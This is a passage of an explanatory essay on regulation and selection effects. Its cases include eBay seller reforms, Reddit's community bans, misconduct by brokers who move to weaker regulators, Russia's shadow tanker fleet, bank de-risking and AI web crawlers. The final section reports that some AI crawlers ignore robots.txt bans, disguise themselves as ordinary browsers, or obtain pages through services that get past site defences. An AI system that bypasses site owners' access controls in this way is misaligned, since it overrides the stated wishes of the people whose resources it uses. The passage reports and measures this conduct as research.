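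The samples also differ. Klein and colleagues chose their sellers a year before the reform, so they missed any exploiter who joined during that year. Hui and colleagues argue that the remaining sellers were unlikely to leave because they were so well established. But when they applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to the shift away from bad sellers. The difference in samples therefore seems to explain less of the disagreement than the difference in definitions does.

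Bad sellers also tend to leave even without a reform. By May 2009, 33% of the low-rated sellers in Klein and colleagues' sample had gone, compared with 18% of the high-rated ones. Klein and colleagues tested whether departures sped up in May 2008. Hui and colleagues instead assume in their basic calculation that every seller would have kept the same market share, so they attribute some of this ordinary decline to the reform. When Hui and colleagues tried to correct for earlier trends, the share attributed to selection rose to at least 61%, which is somewhat reassuring.

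Their evidence that bad sellers left is much weaker. The estimated rise in the exit rate is 16.5 percentage points if three months without a sale counts as leaving, but only 1.6 points if the cutoff is six months. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that shares two of the same authors, describes low-quality sellers as shrinking dramatically without leaving. On that reading, the two teams hardly disagree about exit.

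Neither study had a similar market without the reform to compare with eBay, and 2008 was an unusual year for shopping. Still, star ratings had shown almost no trend before the change and rose soon after it, and Hui and colleagues found that buyers became about 5 percentage points less likely to go six months without buying. The reform probably improved eBay, and there is no sign that it drove out good sellers.

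### A badge that fewer sellers could earn

In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated" one that was harder to get. Both badges required good ratings and a certain volume of sales, but the new one also required very few low star ratings and very few complaints, which eBay counted from its own records. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%, and sellers without one could still trade.

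Making a quality badge harder to earn changes what buyers infer about sellers without one. Suppose there are equal numbers of poor, middling and excellent sellers, whose goods are worth 2, 6 and 10 to a buyer, and buyers can see only the badge. If middling and excellent sellers both have it, buyers pay 8 for goods with a badge and 2 for goods without. If only excellent sellers have it, the prices become 10 and 4. Excellent sellers gain 2. Poor sellers also gain 2, because buyers can no longer tell them apart from middling sellers, who lose 4. A stricter badge should therefore attract more poor and excellent newcomers and fewer middling ones.

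To test this, *Raising the Bar* compared about 400 product categories. It applied the new criteria to sellers who already had a badge to estimate what share of them each category would lose. The share ranged from under 10% to about 50%. In the first three months, a category that lost 10% more of its badged sellers than another gained about 1.2% more newcomers. This difference had disappeared after six months, but newcomers' average quality rose and stayed higher. The study measured quality as the share of all sales that earned a positive rating, so a sale with no rating counted against the seller.

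"Newcomer" is slightly misleading because about 87% of these sellers already sold on eBay and were entering a new category. The study therefore shows more about where existing sellers chose to trade than about who joined eBay.

Xiang Hui, one of the economists, said in the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) that stricter requirements also bring in more very low-quality sellers. The 2019 version of the study gives weaker evidence for this than for the gain at the top, because quality rose significantly among the best fifth of newcomers, while the fall among the worst could be due to chance. Hui also suggested that a ride-hailing company might do better to lower its requirements for drivers, because passengers need a decent driver more than a brilliant one.

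Among sellers already in a category, those who lost the badge and regained it within three months improved most clearly. eBay later based the badge on measures such as on-time shipping and unresolved claims, and the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) reports that sellers improved on those measures, particularly if they were close to the cut-off. This is good for buyers if the measures capture what they care about. Such a badge gives sellers little reason to improve if they have no hope of earning it, and none if they intend to cheat and vanish.

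### Reddit closes 2,000 communities

On 29 June 2020 the discussion site Reddit closed about 2,000 of its communities for promoting hatred, in what became known as the Great Ban. Most members of those communities could still use the rest of the site.

Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, studied 15 of the most popular Reddit communities closed in the ban. They identified 16,828 regulars, who had commented at least once a month from December 2019 to March 2020, and collected their comments elsewhere on Reddit from the seven months before and after the ban. A program scored each comment's toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful it was, from 0 to 1.

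Of the 16,540 regulars who had also been active elsewhere on the site, 15.6% never commented again during the seven months after the ban. Those who left had been somewhat more toxic than those who stayed, with a median score of 0.153 against 0.137, and the same was true in 14 of the 15 communities. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only roughly right, the departures account for about a fifth of the total improvement, and milder comments from those who stayed account for the rest.

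The original study had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened without the ban. The follow-up by Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added nearly 17,000 regulars from three large communities that Reddit had left open. Only 1.8% of them left over the same period, so the ban probably explains most of the departures. But adding this group reduced the estimated drop in toxicity from 6.6% to 4.1%. The comparison is imperfect, since people who discuss the news in a mainstream forum may differ in many ways from regulars of a banned one.

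About 5% of those who stayed became worse, with toxicity scores rising by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the typical score before the ban (0.137). The original study found that among people whose scores changed by more than 0.25, increases far outweighed decreases in most of the communities, and it interpreted this as a sign of resentment. Some of the imbalance is built into the scale, because a person who starts at 0.137 can rise by 0.25 but can't fall by that much. The follow-up found that the people who became much more toxic generally didn't become more active or get more attention from others, so their effect on everyone else was probably limited.

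The ban therefore changed the mix of users in the intended direction, but not by much. Although toxic users were more likely to leave, most of the regulars stayed, and those who left were only slightly more toxic than those who stayed. Some of those who left may also have taken their hostility to another site, making that site worse.

### Can removing people make a community larger?

Removing hostile members can also keep other people from leaving, as in the earlier example of ordinary members and spammers. In the model by Dwork and colleagues, such a ban can even increase the variety of content on the platform.

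A platform can also hide unwelcome posts instead of removing the people who write them. In the model, the lowest share of welcome posts that a member will put up with is

minimum share = λb ÷ (1 + λb)

where b is the number of welcome posts needed to make up for one unwelcome post, and λ is the fraction of unwelcome posts that get past the filter. Someone with b = 3 needs 75% of posts to be welcome if the platform hides nothing. If it hides two-thirds of the posts that this person dislikes, λ is one-third and the minimum drops to 50%.

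However, Dwork and colleagues show that better filtering can shrink a community, even if the platform chooses the best possible limit on what people may post. If a filter hides mainstream posts from people with extreme views, they have a reason to stay and keep posting. Some of their posts will get past other members' filters, and mainstream members may leave because of them.

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) tested whether hiding offensive posts affects how people use Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join with their real names and addresses. They ran two randomised trials, each with 100,000 people, half of whom had a filter. In the first trial, in 2022, the filter hid comments only after someone had reported them, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, it scored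 posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. In both trials, people with the filter did not visit more, post more or write fewer offensive posts than people without it, though the trials were large enough to detect very small differences.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a cleaner platform to attract many more people, but less of a problem for the model. In the 2022 trial, people had been seeing about 2 offensive comments a month out of some 330, so hardly anyone would have been close to leaving over them. The trials also covered only people who still used Nextdoor, not those it had already put off. And because the researchers assigned the filter to individuals, the neighbours of someone who had it might still see everything. Detecting a chain of departures, or its prevention, would require a trial that filtered whole neighbourhoods.

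Hiding a post also doesn't penalize its author, who may never find out. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier Facebook study in which removing comments and notifying the commenters made them less likely to write similar ones, while silently hiding comments had no significant effect. A bad seller on eBay, by contrast, could see the negative ratings and lose customers because of them.

### More detection at little cost to the honest

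eBay's reforms worked with information that buyers already had, or that eBay had already recorded. A good seller had nothing to prepare, whereas app developers facing the EU's privacy law had to pay for advice, and well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia lost their work. The Great Ban is a less tidy case, because harmless members of the closed communities lost them along with everyone else. But they could keep their accounts and go on talking elsewhere on Reddit, and people who had never visited those communities had nothing to do at all.

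If the operator in the worked example drops the paperwork and keeps everything else, the break-even detection rate falls from 40% to 30%. At a 40% detection rate, 72 of the 80 honest participants then stay instead of 48, along with 14 exploiters, so the share of exploiters falls from 20% to 16%.

Dropping the paperwork doesn't help enough if inspectors still catch only 20% of exploiters. All 20 exploiters stay, 8 honest participants leave because of wrongful penalties, and the share of exploiters rises to 22%. eBay's feedback reform avoided this problem because it made bad sellers easier to identify and put little burden on good ones.

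## What happens when participants can move to a weaker regulator?

An exploiter who leaves one market can keep cheating in another, as some of the hostile users who left Reddit after its mass ban may have done. Moving an activity to wherever the rules are weaker is known as regulatory arbitrage. Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the price difference it exploits, because traders who buy wheat where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive bring the two prices together. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, points out that regulatory arbitrage has no such limit, because the difference in cost lasts as long as the difference in rules, no matter how many people move.

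A strict regulator can appear successful because exploiters have moved to a weaker one. In the worked example, the rule left 48 honest participants earning 6 each and 20 exploiters earning 10 each. Suppose a neighbouring market has no rule, and its wary buyers pay only 5.5. Exploiters move there because they can earn 10.5, including the 5 from cheating, while honest participants stay because they would earn only 5.5. The share of exploiters in the strict market falls from 29% to zero, but all 20 are still cheating people in the neighbouring market.

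### Brokers with bad records

In the United States, people who give financial advice can work under several regulators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, licenses brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees many investment advisers. A third body covers dealers in commodity contracts, and each state licenses people who sell insurance. These jobs overlap. An indexed annuity, for example, counts as insurance, though its payout depends on how a market index performs.

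Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million people who were FINRA brokers at some point between 2010 and 2020. Earlier research had assumed that brokers who disappeared from FINRA's public records had left finance. Honigsberg and colleagues matched the names against three other sets of records and found that 34% of those who left were still licensed elsewhere. Their definition of serious misconduct included criminal or regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations of improper behaviour, but not settlements of customer complaints.

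| Where the brokers were in 2020 | Number | Share with serious misconduct on record |
|---|---|---|
| Still with FINRA | 807,000 | 4.6% |
| In none of the four regimes | 262,000 | 4.6% |
| Out of FINRA but licensed elsewhere | 134,000 | 7.8% |
| The part of that group licensed to sell insurance | 51,000 | 11.9% |

(The first two rows come from subtracting the study's published totals.) Brokers who left finance had about the same record as those who stayed with FINRA. People who left FINRA but kept working in finance had worse records. If they had all stayed, about 5.1% of FINRA's brokers would have had serious misconduct on record, so their departure slightly lowered that share under the strict regulator.

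Selling insurance is attractive to people with a bad record. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories on a free website, but there is no national equivalent for insurance sellers, and Honigsberg and colleagues found only three states that included misconduct in the standard licence search. Some states take action against one seller in 100 each year, and others against one in 1,000. Insurance sellers also usually work with several companies at once, so no single company is responsible for their conduct.

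The timing suggests that some advisers use insurance as a refuge. After a first serious offence, the chance that an adviser held an insurance licence rose from 22% to 34%, and it reached 42.5% within five years. The chance of being registered as an investment adviser rose only from 50% to 52.5% in the first year. Part of any such rise comes from the sample itself, so comparing the two licences is more informative than looking at either figure alone.

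Over 90% of those who left FINRA and carried on elsewhere already held the other licence, so "moving" is a slightly misleading word. They dropped the stricter licence and kept the weaker one, in some cases because FINRA had barred them. The mix of insurance sellers therefore changed less than the table suggests. About 6,000 of the roughly 2.3 million sellers were former brokers with serious misconduct on record, and most of them were already insurance sellers before they left FINRA. After leaving, they probably did more of their business under the weaker regulator.

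Moves to a weaker regulator matter because some people with bad records reoffend. Each year, 2.0% of FINRA brokers with serious misconduct in their past committed another serious offence, compared with 2.6% of former brokers with such a past who sold insurance. Former brokers with clean records were no more likely to offend than those who stayed, so leaving FINRA is not in itself a warning sign. The true gap may be wider, since insurance regulators have fewer ways of detecting misconduct.

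All this shows where brokers went, but not that strict rules caused them to move. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) comes closer to showing cause. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to nudge bad brokers out of the industry, and the study concludes that the proposals led thousands of high-risk brokers to leave. Most of them stayed in financial services, and the study puts the share now registered as insurance sellers at 98%. Those who had committed misconduct as brokers still had high rates of misconduct in insurance.

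Those rules removed the people FINRA wanted to remove, so it could fairly call them a success, but it is much less clear whether customers as a whole were better off. More than half of the brokers with serious misconduct who left FINRA over the decade seem to have left finance altogether, which protected people who might have become their customers. The rest could still sell retirement products to people who couldn't easily look up the brokers' past.

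### The same advisers under a weaker supervisor

Former brokers who now work in insurance might reoffend more because the worst brokers moved there, or because weaker supervision let them behave worse. A 2012 change in the law helps separate these explanations because it moved advisers to a different supervisor without giving them a choice.

The SEC supervised "midsize" advisory firms, which manage between $25 million and $100 million, until the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, moved most of them to state regulators so that the SEC could concentrate on hedge funds and other private funds. The rules stayed the same, including the duty to put clients' interests first. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared complaints against these firms with complaints against somewhat larger firms that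 stayed with the SEC, before and after the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in share prices.

Complaints against the midsize firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the others, an increase of 30% to 40% on the average rate of about 1%. Charoenwong and colleagues found the same result when they compared these firms with midsize firms in New York and Wyoming, which had stayed under SEC oversight.

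Complaints rose most in the states with the weakest regulators and among firms far from the regulator's office. If they had risen because state regulators were easier to complain to, or better at encouraging people to come forward, the increase should have been largest in the states with the best-resourced regulators. Individual advisers with earlier complaints against them and firms whose clients were mostly ordinary savers accounted for more of the increase. The exact size of the effect is less certain because the SEC had fewer firms to watch after 2012. The larger firms may have started behaving better as a result, which would make the decline in conduct among midsize firms look bigger than it was.

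No firm chose its regulator here, so the increase is moral hazard, meaning that much the same firms behaved worse under weaker supervision. An exploiter who moves from a strict regime to a weak one may therefore do more harm than before, even if the total number of exploiters across both regimes stays the same. Before the change, according to Charoenwong and colleagues, policymakers discussed only what it would cost firms to file the new paperwork.

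### A price cap on Russian oil

The advisers with bad records moved to the weaker regime, and most of the others stayed. When Western governments capped the price of Russian oil, law-abiding shipowners and insurers had to give up business, and less careful ones took it over.

In December 2022, the EU stopped buying Russian crude oil delivered by sea. It also joined the G7 countries in barring Western companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude bound for other countries unless it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. Western firms provide much of the world's shipping insurance, so the governments hoped Russia would accept the lower price to get its oil to market.

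Suppose a buyer in India will pay $70 a barrel. A seller who uses a Western tanker gets $60, while one who pays an extra $6 a barrel for a tanker with no Western connections keeps $64, so the seller picks the second. That tanker's owner can charge more than usual because law-abiding owners have to refuse the cargo, so the cap in effect rewards anyone willing to ignore it. Marina Civil's *A black market in ‘black gold’* describes a Russian decree that forbade exporters to sell under the cap, which shut out mainstream ships with Western insurance. Russia hurriedly bought about 400 ships instead, for around $15 billion.

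These ships and others like them make up the "shadow fleet", a loose name for tankers with obscure owners and doubtful flags or insurance. Iran, Venezuela and North Korea had used such ships for years, but on a smaller scale. New Strategy Center's *The Shape of Putins Shadows* (2026) puts Russia's fleet at just over 100 ships at the start of 2022 and more than 400 by mid-2023. Later totals vary widely with the definition. A Ukrainian government catalogue listed 1,337 ships in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian shadow fleet*. Far fewer work for Russia at any one time. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, counted 285 tankers carrying Russian oil in October 2026, 184 of them in the shadow fleet.

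Mainstream firms have only partly left the Russian oil trade. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that ships with owners or insurers in the G7 countries and their allies still carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, while shadow tankers carried the rest.

Not everyone in the shadow fleet is an exploiter in the sense used so far. China and India never adopted the cap, so a Chinese owner who carries Russian oil to China may not be breaking any Chinese law. But the ships that took over the trade put other people at greater risk than the ships they replaced.

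### Old ships and false flags

Of the 184 shadow tankers, 93% were more than 15 years old. Only 78 had Russian insurance, according to KSE Institute, and 70 of those were under sanctions, which would complicate paying for a spill on a foreign coast. In May 2023 the *Pablo*, an old tanker that had worked in the Iranian oil trade, exploded off Malaysia, and three of its crew were lost. In January 2025 the *Eventin* lost power off Germany's Baltic coast with about 99,000 tonnes of Russian oil on board, and tugs had to bring it under control. Two incidents don't establish that shadow tankers have more accidents than other ships of the same age, but they show that the cost would fall on countries like Malaysia and Germany, which had no say in how the owners maintained these ships.

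Every merchant ship is supposed to sail under the flag of a country that registers it and checks that it is safe. Owners can choose a lenient register, and shadow tankers change flags often. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. KSE Institute found that 20 of them had switched from the flags of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have since changed flags again, mostly to Russia's.

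Some ships go further and claim a registration they don't have. Wickenden counted 40 shadow vessels under false flags at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. By then, Western governments had persuaded several countries to strike sanctioned ships off their registers, and navies had begun to stop ships without a valid flag. But many of the ships switched flags rather than give up the trade. Over the same year, the number of Russian-flagged tankers delivering oil for the shadow fleet rose from 20 to 62, and their share of its deliveries rose from 6% to 47%. KSE Institute reported in May 2026 that 22% of Russian-flagged vessels had once used a false flag.

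*Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Russia had gained from distancing itself from these ships because it could avoid responsibility for them. If so, the pressure achieved something by forcing Russia to acknowledge its link to them, but the ships were still old. A false flag also doesn't always stop a voyage. EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026, confirmed that its flag was false and then let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026).

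The fleet that carries Russian oil is therefore older and worse insured than it would be without the price cap. The mainstream fleet may well have improved slightly, since many shadow tankers are old ships that mainstream owners were glad to sell. A study of only Western-insured tankers would find fewer old ships and miss the decline in the fleet that carries Russian oil.

### Did the cap still cost Russia money?

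Reducing what Russia can spend on its war might justify a worse mix of ships, but economists disagree about how large a reduction the cap caused.

Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, estimate that by March 2023 Russia had to accept $32 a barrel less for its main grade of crude than in January 2022, after allowing for changes in world prices. They attribute nearly half of the discount to the longer voyage to India and the other $17 to the bargaining power of Indian buyers, who knew that Russia had lost its European customers. Both effects come from the EU's refusal to buy the oil. The published version, Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2026), concludes that the cap itself had a negligible direct effect on export prices. In summarising the work, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas adds that the cap did make Russia spend money on tankers, and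 its economists treat this as the cap's main effect on Russia's war funds. Using the $15 billion estimate, those ships cost around $7 or $8 for each barrel Russia now exports by sea in a year, though Russia paid for them only once and still has them.

Wolfram (2024), who had worked on the policy at the US Treasury, disputed this account in *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil* and defended the cap's part in reducing Russian revenue. The two explanations are hard to distinguish. An Indian refiner who knows that Russia can use Western tankers only at $60 has a good reason not to offer $75, and the low price would look like bargaining power in the data. Kilian and colleagues repeated the $32 estimate and its two causes in a reply to Wolfram.

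Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the cap with. The EU had been preparing to ban its companies from handling Russian oil at any price, and the cap relaxed that ban. Compared with the full ban, the cap probably kept some law-abiding shipowners in the trade, and it kept oil flowing to the rest of the world, which was one of its aims. But it still drove out others who would have stayed if there had been no rule. The European Commission's president proposed a full ban again in 2026, but the plan was still unresolved by August, according to Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026).

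Revenue figures alone can't settle the matter, because they follow the world oil price. At the end of 2025 Russian crude sold for as little as $33 a barrel in Baltic and Black Sea ports, and the government's oil and gas revenue was 24% lower than in 2024, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *Peculiarities of the functioning of the rf's shadow fleet*. (Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work, but the price comes from Argus, a commercial price-reporting firm.) Then a war involving Iran pushed prices up. Wickenden found that Russia earned more from fossil fuels in October 2026 than in any month since December 2022, even though the EU had lowered the cap and fixed it at $44 in July.

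Those figures also show how far the departure of mainstream ships has weakened the cap. Russia's seaborne oil earned about €437 million a day in October, or very roughly $90 a barrel. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut this revenue by 25%. If the cap applied to every barrel, reducing the price from $90 to $30 would cut revenue by two-thirds. The 25% estimate is what one would expect if the cap reached only the 37% of oil that still travels with Western ships or insurance, since two-thirds of 37% is about 25%.

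Part of the oil in that 37% is probably shipped with false statements of its price. Western tankers can't lawfully carry Russian crude sold at $90 a barrel when the cap is $44, although some cargoes are exempt and refined products have their own caps. Some of the firms that stayed may be less law-abiding than the ones that left.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

Shipowners could decide for themselves whether a cargo was worth the risk, but under anti-money-laundering rules, banks often make that decision for their customers. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and they can face enormous fines if they fail. Many have responded by closing the accounts of whole classes of customers, such as money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones and banks in poor countries. This practice, called de-risking, removes only the bank's own risk.

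Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a money-transfer firm and spends $15,000 on checking its payments. If there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that a criminal payment slips through and leads to a $50 million fine, fines cost the bank an average of $25,000 a year. The bank therefore loses an average of $20,000 a year on the account and closes it, even if the firm is honest. Better records would save the account only if they made the checks much cheaper or the fine much less likely. In the exit model, an honest participant leaves because its own payoff is too low, but here the bank drops a firm that might gladly pay more to stay, without asking it to.

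Banks can drop other banks in the same way. A correspondent bank holds accounts for foreign banks and passes on their payments. A small bank in the Pacific, for example, needs a correspondent in New York to send or receive dollars. If the correspondent closes the account because it considers the whole country too risky, a careful exporter who uses the small bank loses that route for dollar payments, as do any money launderers.

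The payments may continue. The Pacific bank may find another correspondent or send its dollars through a bank in a third country. Customers who can't find another bank may turn to cash couriers and informal networks, where police have few records to follow.

It is harder to say which pool of customers gets worse. Banks that close accounts presumably end up with fewer launderers and fewer honest money-transfer firms as customers, though a launderer with a respectable-looking company in a well-regarded country may still keep an account. De-risking is a plausible case of a worsening mix, but to confirm it, someone would have to count how many launderers and how many honest customers lost their accounts, and find out where both groups took their money.

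### Counting every place participants can go

A regulator usually reports on the people it regulates, and all three cases show why these reports can mislead. Adding a report from the weaker regulator doesn't necessarily help.

Suppose a strict market has 90 honest participants and 10 exploiters, and a weak one has 60 honest participants and 40 exploiters. The strict market tightens its rules, and 15 honest participants and 5 exploiters move to the weak one. The share of exploiters falls from 10% to about 6% in the strict market. It also falls in the weak market, from 40% to 37.5%, because only a quarter of the newcomers are exploiters. Both regulators can truthfully report a smaller share of exploiters, although the same 50 are still operating across the two markets.

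Now suppose that an exploiter harms one customer a month under strict supervision and three under weak supervision. This matches the direction, though not the size, of what happened to the midsize advisers. The number of people harmed then rises from 130 a month to 140. Evaluations should therefore compare total harm across every place participants could go with what it would have been without the new rule. They should also include those who left honest work altogether and the customers who can no longer find anyone to serve them.

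Total harm across the two markets is hard to measure because weak regulators tend to keep poor records. If the strict regulator records 80% of the harm in its market and the weak one records 20%, recorded harm can fall from 32 cases a month to 31 while actual harm rises by ten. Someone adding up official complaints would therefore conclude that harm had fallen.

Researchers can avoid some of the problem by tracking people and ships instead of regimes. Honigsberg and colleagues had to match names across four sets of records to see what became of brokers, and they recommend a single public database of everyone who gives financial advice, whatever their licence. Tankers are supposed to keep the same identification number for life, so researchers can trace a ship through several names and flags. Launderers and the owners of closed bank accounts have no such number. Most sellers on online platforms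 don't have one either, which is one reason common standards across agent marketplaces would depend on some way of recognising the same supplier when it reappears.

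## Are honest web crawlers punished for identifying themselves?

A web crawler is a program that fetches pages automatically, for example to build a search index or to collect text for training an AI model. Its operator can give it any name, whereas a tanker has a permanent number. Many site owners want to keep AI crawlers out, but the usual way of asking works only on crawlers that use their real names and comply. Access to websites is therefore an early test, with AI software, of whether a rule burdens honest operators most.

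### A rule for bots that give their names

A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt at the site's root address, listing bots by name and the pages each should leave alone. Two lines are enough to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing every page. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but compliance has always been voluntary, and a bot can fetch the forbidden pages anyway.

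A program that requests a web page also sends a short text, called a user agent, that identifies the browser or bot. The program's operator can write anything there, so a ban on GPTBot applies only to visitors that call themselves GPTBot. A site owner can ban all bots, but a bot that poses as Chrome can ignore that ban too, and the owner's records will list it as a human reader.

Each operator therefore chooses whether to declare its bot and whether to obey the site's rules. An honest crawler does both. In the exit model, the pages it gives up are its compliance cost, and a disguised crawler has no such cost.

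### What an obedient crawler misses

The disadvantage to honest crawlers matters more because reputable news sites ban AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which judges how accurate news outlets are. They checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 AI bot names. In May 2025, among sites with the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023.

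Among sites with a robots.txt file, about 52.5% of the reputable ones and 4.8% of the misinformation ones banned GPTBot entirely. If GPTBot obeys these bans, it can read roughly 1,630 of the 3,299 reputable sites that were still running and 650 of the 672 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites then make up 28% of the sites it can read, up from 17% without the bans.

Those percentages apply only to the study's list of sites, and news sites are unusually strict. Among popular sites of all kinds, only 8.4% ban GPTBot, according to *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) by Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also did not examine training data. Having worse free pages to collect doesn't necessarily lead to a worse model, because a developer can discard unreliable pages after fetching them or pay reputable publishers for a licence. Those steps do make it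 more expensive to run an honest crawler.

The same study tested more directly whether a crawler can lose access just by giving a well-known name. Some sites block certain bots rather than only asking them to stay away. The researchers requested each site's homepage under a made-up name, then again as ClaudeBot, the training crawler of the AI company Anthropic, changing only the name. About a quarter of the sites that had answered the first request blocked the second.

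These refusals didn't worsen the mix of sites, because reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot at similar rates (24.8% and 25.6%). Under another Anthropic name, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Most of the difference in what crawlers collect comes from robots.txt, which restricts only crawlers that obey it. A crawler that gives its name but ignores the file faces only the refusals, and a well-disguised one avoids both.

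Obeying robots.txt doesn't seem to gain a crawler much. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, makes no promise to follow robots.txt. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 38.5% of the sites it checked ban Bytespider and about 38% ban GPTBot, which does make that promise.

Site owners do sometimes react to bad behaviour. In July 2024, a month after news reports that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of the sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed went from partly restricting its crawler to banning it completely. But they set the ban in robots.txt, so it depended on the crawler following a file it had reportedly ignored.

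### Which bots obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded visits by 130 self-declared bots to 36 Duke University websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they also changed the instructions in the robots.txt file every two weeks. They started with the site's ordinary file, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then restricted most bots to one section, and finally banned most bots from the whole site. Eight bots, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the last two restrictions.

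Compliance is the share of a bot's requests that fitted the instruction. Under the total ban, a bot could still fetch robots.txt itself.

| | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by requests | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches pages for users) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
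| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (a browser run by a program) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

On average, bots obeyed stricter instructions less often. Part of the drop comes from how the study measured compliance, because many bots already waited 30 seconds without being asked, and a bot that visited only once counted as having waited. Kim and colleagues also tested each version of the instructions only once, in a fixed order, on one site.

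The average hides large differences between bots. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User obeyed the total ban completely, fetching nothing but the file, while Bytespider almost entirely ignored it. The ban reduced the number of bots reading the site but left a worse mix, mostly bots that ignore instructions.

Some disobedience may have been carelessness. During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file. Other bots were probably impostors. Kim and colleagues found 18 well-known bot names whose visits nearly always came from one company's network but occasionally came from elsewhere. Visitors calling themselves Googlebot, for example, came from more than 20 other networks. Many sites give Google's crawler special permission, so impostors have a reason to use its name. These visits were rare, at 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name, but the university was already filtering out many impostors.

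### Counting the bots that ignore the file

The most widely quoted figures on how often AI bots ignore sites' instructions come from TollBit, a company that charges the bots for access to publishers' sites. It counts a bypass when a bot it can identify requests a page the site has told that bot to avoid. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reported that bypasses rose from 3.3% of AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. They had reached 30% by the end of 2025, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

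Bypasses could have increased even if bots were no more likely to ignore robots.txt. A bot that never reads the file commits more bypasses as more sites ban it, and bans were spreading.

TollBit's latest report covers the first half of 2026 and 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of the page-fetching bots TollBit identified reached forbidden pages on European sites. This figure is reported as a share of bots, while the earlier figures are shares of requests, so the difference doesn't mean that bypassing has halved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name.

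Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that bots ignored the typical European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the typical North American site's. TollBit also found more scraping in Europe, but the security firms Cloudflare and DataDome don't see the same gap in their data, so TollBit's mix of customers may explain some of the gap.

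The figures also make little-known bots look good. Only 9% of European sites ban Claude-User, the bot that fetches pages for Anthropic's users, so it has few bans to break. PPC Land points out that a low count of broken bans may only mean that a bot is obscure.

ChatGPT-User obeyed Duke's total ban in early 2025. By the last quarter of that year, 42% of its requests in TollBit's data went to sites that had banned it, and in December OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of the bot. The bot still gives its real name. Much of what TollBit counts therefore comes from operators who openly dispute that the rule applies, and very little can come from disguised bots, because they don't appear in the count.

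Agents inside new browsers such as Perplexity's Comet seem to load pages from the user's own computer and identify themselves as Chrome, according to TollBit (2026). Other companies rent out software-controlled browsers or fetch pages to order, and some advertise that they can get past a site's defences. TollBit catalogued these suppliers and found that many don't follow robots.txt unless the customer asks them to. An AI company can therefore buy pages from them without its own crawler violating robots.txt.

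TollBit sells paywalls and controls, so it benefits from alarming figures and could exaggerate the importance of bypassing. But the undeclared traffic it can't detect would make its count too low.

### Have declared crawlers lost ground?

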